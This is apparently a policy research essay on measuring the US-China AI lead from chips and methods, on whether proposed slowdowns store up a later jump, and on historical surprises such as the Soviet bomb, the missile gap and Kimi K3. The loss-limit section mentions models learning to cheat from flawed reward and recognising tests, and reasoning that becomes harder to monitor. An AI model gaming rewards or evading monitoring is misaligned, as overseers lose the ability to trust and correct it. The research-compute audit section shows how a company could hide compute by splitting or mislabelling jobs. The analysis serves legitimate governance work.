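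Beijing can also misjudge the United States. Anthropic's internal models lead its products by three to four months, which at g = 24 corresponds to 2.2 to 2.9 times as much effective compute. A Chinese analyst who looked only at the Claude models on sale would be about as wrong as an American who missed 1.6 million smuggled H100e.

These corrections apply to a lead estimated from chips. Subtracting them from CAISI's estimate of eight months would usually be a mistake, because tests of a released model already reflect the chips that trained it. McGuire says that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, those chips had already raised its scores. Only chips that were idle or in use for an unreleased model could still produce a surprise.

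The two kinds of estimate can also serve as a rough check on each other. If 72% of the world's 20 million H100e were in the United States at the end of 2025, the country had about 12 times the 1.2 million counted for China. At g = 24, that is a lead of 9.4 months, which is longer than most of the test results suggest. Adding the median smuggling estimate to China's total reduces the lead to 7.7 months. Smuggled chips could help explain why Chinese models do better than expected from the official count. But distillation could explain this equally well, and so could the fact that several companies split the American chips.

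### Where the formula misleads

The largest weakness is that a country's chips don't all work on one model. Suppose China's largest training run uses 50,000 H100e and a secret site adds another 100,000. This triples the run, which is worth 4.1 months at g = 24. That is more than the formula gives for 1.6 million smuggled H100e spread evenly over every use. If the chips were instead scattered among hundreds of companies serving customers, they might add nothing to the best Chinese model. The leader would also keep improving while China linked its sites.

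Compute is a poor guide to the lead when the two sides' methods differ. In an extreme case from Epoch AI's 2025 data, xAI's Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations to train, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about 4.2 × 10^24, or 119 times less. If both companies had used equally efficient methods, this gap would mean a lead of 18 months at g = 24. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking came out four months after Grok 4 and scored only 2.4 points lower. Epoch AI calls its figure for Grok 4 speculative, but even if the true number were ten times smaller, the formula would still give a lead of over nine months.

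Whether the errors are related matters as much as how large they are. Take the earlier case of an analyst who might be wrong by a factor of 1.5 about a rival's chips, 2 about the share used for training and 2 about its methods. At g = 24, these are errors of 1.5, 2.6 and 2.6 months. If a single policy of secrecy causes all three, they add up to 6.8 months. If they are unrelated, they will partly cancel out, and the usual rule for combining independent errors gives

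√(1.5² + 2.6² + 2.6²) ≈ 4 months

An analyst who assumes the errors are independent would report a margin of four months around the lead, but the correct margin against a rival that hides everything is nearly seven months.

Hidden chips matter more, and a follower's secret methods less, if the benefit of a new method grows with compute. Suppose it grows as compute to the power of 0.35, as it seems to have done for the change from LSTMs to Transformers. A method worth a factor of six to the leader is then worth only 2.7 to a follower with a tenth of the compute, and the follower's secret takes 3.7 months off the lead instead of 6.8. Having 2.33 times as many chips would increase the benefit of such a method by about a third, which is worth another month.

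The formula also assumes that g is constant. If AI-run research doubled both the leader's and the follower's pace, g would rise from 24 to 24², or 576. Once that pace had lasted long enough, a 20-fold advantage would equal a lead of less than six months instead of 11. An analyst tracking only the months would report that the lead had halved, even though neither side had gained on the other in effective compute.

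Outsiders might not notice the change in pace until some time after it began. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the speed of progress within two to three months, using benchmark scores alone. If only the leader had sped up, its lead would by then have grown by two to three months of progress at the old pace. The simulations also assume that outsiders keep getting new scores, which they would not if the leader stopped releasing its best models.

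## Whether slowing down stores up a later jump

If the leading developers agreed not to train stronger models for a year, factories would still deliver chips and researchers would still have ideas. Whoever broke the limit first could then use a year's worth of new chips and ideas in a single training run. The resulting jump in capability could be sudden, and it could also change who leads, because the developer that makes it might not be the one that was ahead when the limit began.

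How far it could jump depends on what kept growing behind the limit. Suppose that, without a limit, training compute would have grown fourfold in the year and methods would have improved sixfold, so that effective compute grew 24-fold. A developer that resumes with an effective compute J times what it had before recovers 12 × ln(J) / ln(24) of the twelve months:

| What kept growing during the limit | Possible jump (J) | Months recovered |
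|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1× | 0 |
| Methods, at half the usual rate | 2.4× | 3.4 |
| Chips | 4× | 5.2 |
| Methods | 6× | 6.8 |
| Chips and methods | 24× | 12 |

These are upper limits, because they assume that the developer can use everything it has saved up at once.

### Catching up or only resuming

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a limit on training compute leads to a later burst of progress only if the limit ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if progress can then return to where it would have been. At one extreme, a developer that resumes after a pause catches up completely. At the other, it continues at its old speed from where it stopped, so a one-year pause leaves it a year behind where it would have been. The post places the truth somewhere between these extremes but doesn't estimate where.

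One reason to expect less than full recovery after a slowdown is that teams learn things from large training runs that they can't learn by waiting. A run of 10^28 operations would go better if the same team had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, though the post doesn't estimate how much better.

A pause that hurt sales would also slow the growth of hardware, because better models bring in the revenue and investment that pay for more chips. But the main proposals of autumn 2026 would let companies keep selling models, so chips would probably keep arriving at close to the usual rate.

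How a limit ends also matters. It could expire, a court could strike it down, or a government could repeal it after what AI Impacts calls a "Sputnik moment", a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957. A repeal driven by fear of a rival would release the reserve just when both governments were most nervous. AI Impacts suggests a ceiling that rises gradually instead of one that disappears on a set date.

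It is also unclear how bad late but rapid progress would be. If two years of progress arrive steadily, governments and safety researchers can react to each step, but if it all comes in a jump at the end, most of their time passes before they know what they are dealing with. AI Impacts thinks time is most valuable late in AI development, when models are powerful enough to study. By that reasoning, a slowdown in 2026 is more useful than one in 2023 would have been, but losing the last few months to a jump would also do more harm than losing earlier ones.

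### The argument for racing

Some people concluded from this that developers should go as fast as they can. If the smartest AI always needs most of the world's chips, no breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of copies, and society can adapt step by step. In 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for speed.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject hardware overhang as a reason to race ahead. They argue that an AI that needed a large share of the world's chips might be just clever enough to find algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand smarter ones run soon afterwards. The chips used for training also become available when it ends. A commenter on the AI Impacts post guessed that GPT-4 trained on about 10,000 chips but could run on about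 eight, which would leave room for more than a thousand copies. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't believe that meeting smarter and smarter AIs as early as possible would teach anyone how to make them safe.

They add that Altman went on to build far more computing hardware, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of spare chips. This is a reason to doubt his sincerity more than the argument itself. The point about freed chips is stronger, because racing also creates an overhang with every large run. But it doesn't rule out a jump when a temporary limit ends, and people who want a slowdown still have to design one that avoids this.

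### Amodei's delay and his waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators with employee-like access to confirm that they have. He does not mean that training should halt. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because people could learn little about the dangers from models that weak, but he thinks an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk.

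*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. A company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days" before using a significantly stronger model to improve later ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

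Research continues during Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, so the run that starts in January can use whatever the company learns in the meantime. Lifland's model of AI progress estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. On those figures, Anthropic would recover over 90% of the six weeks, close to the full catch-up that AI Impacts describes. The true share may be smaller, because Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, according to a commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

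Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland is right, the delay will reduce Anthropic's lead by much less than that suggests, but it will also hardly postpone dangerous AI, for the same reason. It does give Anthropic six weeks to improve security before there is a new model to steal.

A waiting period builds up a reserve of finished models. The reserve can't grow indefinitely, because each model becomes usable after 90 days at most, though 90 days will bring more progress if research speeds up. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, if Anthropic kept it up, would delay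 these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. These are medians of very wide distributions, but they suggest that a short wait repeated for every model achieves more than one longer pause in pretraining.

The rule's weakness is that a thief who stole a company's model could use it for research, while a company that obeys the rule could not.

### A common limit on loss

Pachocki's proposal would stop training at a certain level of pretraining loss. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, under which developers would commit not to pass the first in a series of limits until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of models' written reasoning.

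Methods would pile up here because, as Larsen and colleagues point out, companies would still have every reason to look for better ways to train, and would store what they found. Someone could steal or leak the stored methods, and a company that broke the limit could use them to return quickly to something near the old trend. The reserve would also keep growing for as long as the limit lasted. At a sixfold improvement a year, the stored methods after two years would be 36 times as efficient as those in use when the limit began.

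Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a limit set between GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly identical losses while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5, according to 机器之心.

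A developer can also easily raise a model's loss on purpose. Customers don't pay for low loss, and changing how training winds down or adding a second training goal can raise it without harming the finished product. In an extreme case given by Larsen and colleagues, a model could be extremely capable and still have infinite loss. It can never write the letter Z, so it gives that letter a probability of zero. An auditor would notice that trick, but a subtler one could make a company appear to have stopped at the limit when it had gone well past it.

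Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards smaller base models with very heavy reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning, and a mistake in how one of them awards points can teach a model to cheat. In its automated tests, bad behaviour fell as the base model grew, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise a test. But OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

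Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki's limit would leave a smaller overhang than a cap on all capabilities, because progress after pretraining could continue. But progress that gets around the limit hasn't slowed down. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's further point that laboratories could spend the time finding better ways to train. A loss limit might therefore allow progress after pretraining while storing up improvements in training for later.

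Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up research. Larsen and colleagues would accept Pachocki's limit as it stands, though they would prefer to restrict work on new pretraining methods too. They think an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the later burst does more damage than the extra time prevented, and that there may be no burst if the limit lasts or rises gradually.

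### Capping research and auditing the chips

Larsen and Dean want to limit the compute that goes into research. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute that improves capabilities from 66% to 20% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

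Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 15% reduces it by a factor of 4.4. With Tadepalli's exponent of 0.45 and the same human staff, progress would be about half as fast. If AI did all the research on the same chips, progress would be 4.4 times slower. The cap therefore slows progress more as AI takes over research, which is when its designers most want a slowdown.

Under this limit on research computing, a company can keep buying chips and use them to serve customers. It could move them back to research within days. Returning the chips that research used before would only restore the old pace, so a jump would have to come from the chips bought while the limit was in force. The company would also have fewer new methods saved up to run on them, because its researchers had done fewer experiments.

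The plan depends on knowing what the chips are used for. For every job, each company would log the chips used, who started it, and the code or model involved. AI systems and people would sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as harmless. An outside auditor would check them.

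Larsen and Dean concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic version. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even against such a company, but nobody has tested that figure on a real company. If it means 6% of all the compute a company has, the error for OpenAI, which had 2 to 3 million H100e at the end of 2025, would be 120,000 to 180,000 H100e, more than the secret 100,000-chip site discussed earlier. A single job of that size should be easy to spot in the logs, so a company trying to hide it would have to split it into many innocent-looking jobs.

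The effect on the pace of research would be smaller. A company with a 15% cap that secretly used another 6% would have 1.4 times the permitted compute. Its progress would be about 16% faster with the same human staff, or 40% faster if AI did all the work.

Larsen and Dean worry most about two loopholes, compute outside the company's own records and research classed as something else. Both can happen without an outright lie, because staff under pressure to meet a target may choose the convenient label. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or employees could deceive the executives. Research would be especially hard to recognise if it were disguised as the work of customers whose transcripts the company has agreed not to keep. Larsen and Dean therefore want companies to make the disclosures where false statements carry real penalties, such as in their financial reports.

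Other limits need similar audits. Lifland argues that a company can get around almost any restriction on research, including a waiting period, by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

### Who could use the reserve

A reserve of chips is safer for the leader than a reserve of methods or models, because a rival can steal those over a network but can't steal 100,000 working chips that way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. That argument holds if the limit slows research. It is much less convincing for a limit on loss, because American laboratories would keep discovering methods that China could steal and use at once.

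In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) thinks the United States can slow down without falling behind because its main advantage is having about nine times China's compute, not a few months' lead in research. He estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one could do research about 1.9 times as fast, so it could devote part of its compute to safety and still keep pace. He also thinks slower work might lose little time overall, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026.

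The argument depends on export controls holding and on American laboratories keeping their secrets. Parrack himself warns that theft or distillation could erase much of the lead overnight. Beijing would have reason to distrust such a slowdown, because the American chips would still exist and could return to research in days. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt progress and resume later from a worse position, and prefers a pace that governments can raise or lower. An adjustable pace makes a sudden end to the slowdown less likely, but it would reassure a rival only if the rival could see what the pace was.

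### Whether counting chips still works

All of this gets harder if strong models need few chips. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is more than most of the 2026 Claude models needed. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has been calling for a threshold of 10^25 since June. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s could complete a 10^25 run in 58 days, while a 10^26 run would need 50,000 to finish in the same time. Far more organisations have 5,000 chips than 50,000, so the lower threshold would cover more models but be harder to enforce.

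LessWrong user backslashN sees a serious problem with Plan A, a proposed international agreement under which countries would publish their algorithmic advances. The plan assumes that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If a small cluster is enough, publication helps anyone who has a hidden one. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need.

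Better methods also limit how long such an agreement can work. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 50,000 H100s today, and inspectors can reliably find any site with more than 10,000. If methods improve sixfold a year, a site too small to be reliably found could train that model after ln(5) / ln(6) = 0.9 years, or about 11 months. If the same sixfold improvement took two years, it would take about 22 months. Limits on research into methods would therefore keep chip inspections useful for longer, while publishing every advance would shorten that time.

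Counting chips is a better check on research than on single training runs, because a hidden site that could reproduce a known model would still struggle to match the experiments of a laboratory with millions of chips.

### Designs that leave a small reserve

The proposals differ in how long their reserves keep growing and in how easily a rival could take them:

| Limit | Main reserve | When it stops growing | Can a rival steal it? |
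|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit on loss | Methods | When the limit ends | Yes |
| One delay in pretraining | Methods | When training starts | Yes |
| Waiting period for each model | Finished models | At 60 to 90 days' progress | Yes |
| Cap on research compute | Chips | When purchases slow or the cap ends | Hardly |

A fixed limit on loss with unrestricted research leaves the most dangerous reserve, because it keeps growing and could leak. A cap on research compute combined with a waiting period would probably leave the least that a rival could use, because the cap slows the discovery of methods and the waiting period keeps the stock of unused models small. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) also favours the combination, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period does more in the long run. Chips would still accumulate, so the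 cap would have to rise in steps instead of being lifted all at once. A limit on buying new chips would reduce the reserve further, but none of these proposals includes one.

Evaluators inside the companies could measure the reserve. Every few months, they could train a small model with the company's latest methods and record how much compute it needed to reach a fixed score. If that amount kept falling while the company's largest model stayed the same, the company would be accumulating methods it had not yet used in that model. Small tests would miss gains that appear only at large scale, so they would give a minimum estimate of the reserve. The evaluators could also compare the best internal model with the best one in use. The audits would show how many chips could return to research.

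The clearest evidence would come from the first models after a limit ended. If they returned to the old trend, the limit would have postponed progress instead of preventing it. Anthropic's January run will be an early but poor test. From Fable 5 in June to the internal model of November, Anthropic's models gained about 16 points on the company's capability index, or four to five points every six weeks. Successive public models differed by two to five points, so ordinary variation could hide the effect of the delay.

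## How governments and markets reacted when a lead suddenly looked smaller

In July 1949, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and could not have one before mid-1950. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

### The bomb that came four years early

On 3 September 1949, an American aircraft over the North Pacific collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet atomic test. The news spread slowly even inside the government, and a CIA memorandum of 20 September still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. President Truman told the public about the test three days later.

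American analysts had thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium, and they did not know how much its spies had learned. The Soviet bomb closely copied an American design that Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist, had passed to Moscow. Analysts could make a similar mistake about AI if they both undercounted a rival's chips and missed a stolen method.

The test reopened an argument about the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that nobody yet knew how to build. In October, the government's scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme. On 31 January 1950, Truman met the three officials he had asked to study the question. By their accounts, he asked whether the Russians could build one, heard that they could, and decided within minutes to go ahead. The officials had no firm evidence of a Soviet programme, although one did exist. Truman acted on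 what the Soviets might be able to do.

In April 1950, a US government study known as NSC-68 called for a large military build-up. Defence spending more than tripled over the next few years, but mostly after North Korea invaded the South that June, so the Soviet test explains only part of the increase.

Some Americans wanted to use their advantage before it disappeared. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The White House disowned the speech. A few days later, the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy Russia's atomic bomb sites in a week if ordered to. The historian Marc Trachtenberg has shown that such thinking was much more common in Washington than these two cases suggest. President Eisenhower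 wondered in a private 1953 note whether duty to future generations might require starting a war at the best moment. His administration formally rejected preventive war the next year.

The United States held back even though it had roughly 170 atomic bombs at the end of 1949 and the Soviet Union had one or two at most. According to the theory of preventive war, the case for attacking should have been about as strong as it would ever be. But a military study from May 1949 had found that the planned atomic offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% without forcing a surrender, and the Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. NSC-68 rejected a first strike for much the same reason, and added that many Americans would find one repugnant.

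### The missile gap

The error of the late 1950s ran the other way. In October 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. Analysts who had now been surprised twice had little wish to underestimate Soviet engineers again. Their declassified estimates of Soviet intercontinental missiles show how far they overshot:

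| When the estimate was made | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | Could reach 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |
| Later historians, for 1961 | About four launchers |

The early figures described what Soviet factories could build if Moscow gave the missiles priority. Politicians and newspapers often treated these figures as forecasts. Senator John F. Kennedy used the "missile gap" against the Eisenhower administration in his 1960 presidential campaign. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missile production.

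American U-2 spy planes had found very few launch sites, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the missiles could have been somewhere else. Anyone who looks for hidden chips and finds none has the same problem. The Corona satellites settled the question. The first successful mission, in August 1960, photographed more of the country than all the U-2 flights together, and after another year of missions there were few places left where hundreds of missiles could be.

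The United States had meanwhile sped up its own missile programmes, and from 1959 it placed medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House denied that he had reached a conclusion. The next month Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles anyway. By 1967, the country had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 656 more missiles on 41 submarines. McNamara, who had his own decisions to justify, said that year that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. Pressure from the air force and Congress also pushed the numbers up, but the orders did continue after the evidence for them had disappeared.

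Correcting the estimate with satellite pictures created new dangers. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, a White House aide named Carl Kaysen studied a limited surprise attack on the Soviet nuclear force, which now looked small enough to destroy. He warned that surviving Soviet weapons could still kill millions of Americans, and Kennedy did not adopt the plan. In October, the Pentagon announced that the United States was well ahead. Many historians think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the weakness Washington had exposed.

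### DeepSeek's R1

When the United States first restricted chip exports in October 2022, some experts thought it was at least three years ahead of China in AI (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released on 20 January 2025, made that lead look only months long.

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January, a week after DeepSeek released R1. The fall wiped out about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss any American company had suffered until then. Investors seem to have been most frightened by the $5.6 million cost that DeepSeek had published in December for V3, the model underneath R1. DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying 2.79 million hours of chip time by a rental price of $2 an hour. Its paper said the figure left out earlier research and failed experiments. By that Monday, DeepSeek's app had just become the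 most downloaded in the American App Store and far more people were paying attention, though DeepSeek's ability had not changed.

On the day of the crash, Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. The next day his AI adviser, David Sacks, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. On 29 January, Howard Lutnick, about to become commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had found ways around the chip controls. Officials also began discussing limits on the H20 and imposed them in April.

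The companies planned to spend more even after a cheaper rival appeared. In the first week of February, Alphabet announced plans to invest about $75 billion that year, and Amazon about $100 billion. Such plans take longer than a week to draw up, so R1 can't have caused most of this spending, but it clearly didn't discourage the companies. American technology shares soon recovered as companies announced their investments, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. By July, Nvidia was worth $4 trillion, more than before the crash.

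The government had a better estimate almost at once but did not publish it. A former State Department official writes in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the government held the results for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September. Its parent agency, NIST (2025), announced that the evaluation had found the company's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security. By November, the American lead on Epoch AI's index had grown from about 3 points to 9. R1 had shown that Chinese laboratories could follow quickly, but later evidence did not support the fear that they had drawn level for good or no longer needed many chips.

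### Kimi K3

Eighteen months later, the same thing happened on a smaller scale. CAISI's tests, finished on 8 July 2026, put GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model at its release, about six months behind (NIST, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*). In the week that Moonshot released Kimi K3, an unnamed Anthropic executive still put his company 6 to 12 months ahead of its Chinese rivals, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (*“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了*, 2026). Amodei and many others had expected a Chinese model close to the American best in about another six months, and Elon Musk had suggested early 2027 (Gordon, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock*, 2026).

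Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the model-ranking site Arena, said that he and his colleagues used to put open models six to nine months behind, and that the gap might now be two or three months. Chow wrote that in Washington the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. Alibaba, another Chinese company with a strong new model that week, owns the newspaper Chow was writing for.

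Share prices fell the next day:

| Market or company | Change on 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| South Korean and Taiwanese indexes | Down more than 6% |
| Japanese market | Down 4% |
| TSMC, the chip manufacturer | Down 7% |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | Down 9% |
| Z.ai | Down almost 30% |
| Nvidia, by early afternoon in New York | Down 1.2% |

The national figures are from *US stock futures, Asian markets down on concerns over Chinese AI advances* (2026), and the company figures are from Gordon, who notes that a sell-off in chip shares had already begun. An index of chip companies fell about 10% over the whole week, but part of that fall came before anyone had seen Kimi K3, so the table probably overstates Kimi K3's effect.

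The market reaction also suggests that investors were thinking mainly about who would earn money from AI and how many chips the world would need, rather than about national power. Z.ai is Chinese, yet its shares fell furthest, because Moonshot had just released a better product. Shares in SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 5.4% on the Monday, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). The same article quotes an analyst's calculation that estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined value had dropped by $314 billion, though this figure is uncertain because neither company's shares were publicly traded. Within days, analysts were again predicting that demand for computing power would keep rising (Liu (2026), in *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*).

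Public figures mostly treated Kimi K3 as a reason for what they already wanted. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) collects the first day's comments. Sacks warned that regulation was "how you lose the AI race", the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy, and the AI critic Gary Marcus questioned a trillion dollars of American spending and wanted Congress to investigate.

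The official response resembled the one to R1. Within a week, the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of obtaining servers with Nvidia's banned GB300 chips, using more of them in Thailand, and distilling Anthropic's Fable model (Stan (2026), in *White House*). If he was right, the news was stronger evidence that controls were leaking than that China had caught up by its own methods. His explanation also suited the government, which had promised its controls would work. Nvidia's chief executive, who wants to sell to China, said instead that America should embrace Chinese AI.

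This time the public waited a week for test results, compared with eight months for CAISI's findings on DeepSeek and four years for the end of the missile gap. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the best American models.

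Even after a reassuring test, Washington was still debating how tightly to control access to America's best models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get other countries to use American AI. "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told Chow. In September, CNAS held a debate on how to regulate such models. By late November, the government had accused six Chinese companies of distillation and required licences for large-scale access to foreign data centres. Officials had wanted both kinds of measure before July, so it is hard to tell how much Kimi K3 hastened them.

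Later evidence supports a lead of months. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). By early December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on that index (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). In simulated attacks on networks, it did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which was four months older. UK AISI had put the gap in hacking at four to seven months in July, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that this gap has broadly held. The people who put the lead at weeks were judging from the skills on which Moonshot was strongest.

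### What players do in crisis games

Crisis exercises can simulate a bigger shock than any AI company has yet caused. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants play the senior officials who advise the president on national security (the format is described in RAND's report on another scenario). A facilitator acts as the national security adviser, staff present options, and the group recommends a response. Girven, writing for RAND, lists scenarios from "Cyber Surprise" to "Robot Insurgency".

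RAND ran its Two Moonshots scenario, which involves a Chinese crash programme and an American company that claims to have reached AGI, six times. Predd and colleagues report that participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and discussed giving laboratories access to classified data. Governments and companies took similar steps after R1 and Kimi K3. Participants who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's, while those who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. How much time participants thought they had also depended on how they defined AGI, so two officials could hear the same report and disagree about whether it was an emergency.

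Six runs is a small sample, and all the players take American roles. China's moves are scripted, so the game can't show whether an American response would frighten Beijing into doing something worse. The published results also cover only a small part of RAND's work, since its Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations.

Intelligence Rising, an older game, does have opposing teams, typically four. They represent governments such as the United States and China, as well as technology companies, and compete to develop very powerful AI. The game's organisers reviewed games played from September 2020 to July 2024. They found that government teams that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system, and that this worry had grown over time, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

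The theory of preventive war predicts this behaviour, but it did not happen in 1949 or after. The games may exaggerate how likely it is, because nobody dies when a player orders a strike, the session has to end the same day, and the organisers relied more on their memory of patterns than on counts. However, the players also faced a rival about to deploy an AI that everyone at the table agreed would transform the world, which no real government has faced.

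### How much the record can bear

All four historical shocks caused alarm, but none led to an attack. Governments and companies mostly responded in familiar ways, by building weapons, restricting exports and spending money. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that a single report of a hidden cluster would start a war.

The absence of an attack in these four cases offers little reassurance, because the sample is so small. If each shock had carried a one-in-five chance of an attack, there would still have been a 41% chance of seeing none (0.8^4). Even a one-in-two chance would have produced four peaceful outcomes about 6% of the time. The cases are also not independent, since the alarms and the decisions not to attack all came from the same country, with a similar political system throughout.

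The choice of cases also affects the conclusion, because they all involve great powers that could hurt each other badly. By contrast, when Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007 to stop weapons programmes that it thought would threaten it later, neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States and China both can, so if nuclear deterrence kept the peace after 1949, it should also restrain them from bombing each other's data centres. It restrains sabotage less, since sabotage might never become public. The record of open attacks is therefore a poor guide to the most likely response to an AI surprise.

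The stakes were also lower in the two AI cases. R1 and Kimi K3 brought China closer to the lead without taking it, and hardly anyone thought either model could disarm a rival. Anyone could also download and try them. If officials learned of a secret model from an intelligence report, they couldn't try it themselves, and they might have to decide how to respond before a test like the one of 23 July was possible.

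The Soviet bomb is the better comparison because it was developed in secret, it actually ended the American monopoly, and the United States had the means to attack. Washington held back partly because its generals could not promise that an attack would work. If an American or Chinese president learned that a rival had secretly erased their country's AI lead, advisers would probably have similar doubts about striking data centres, but they might be much more confident about a cyberattack.
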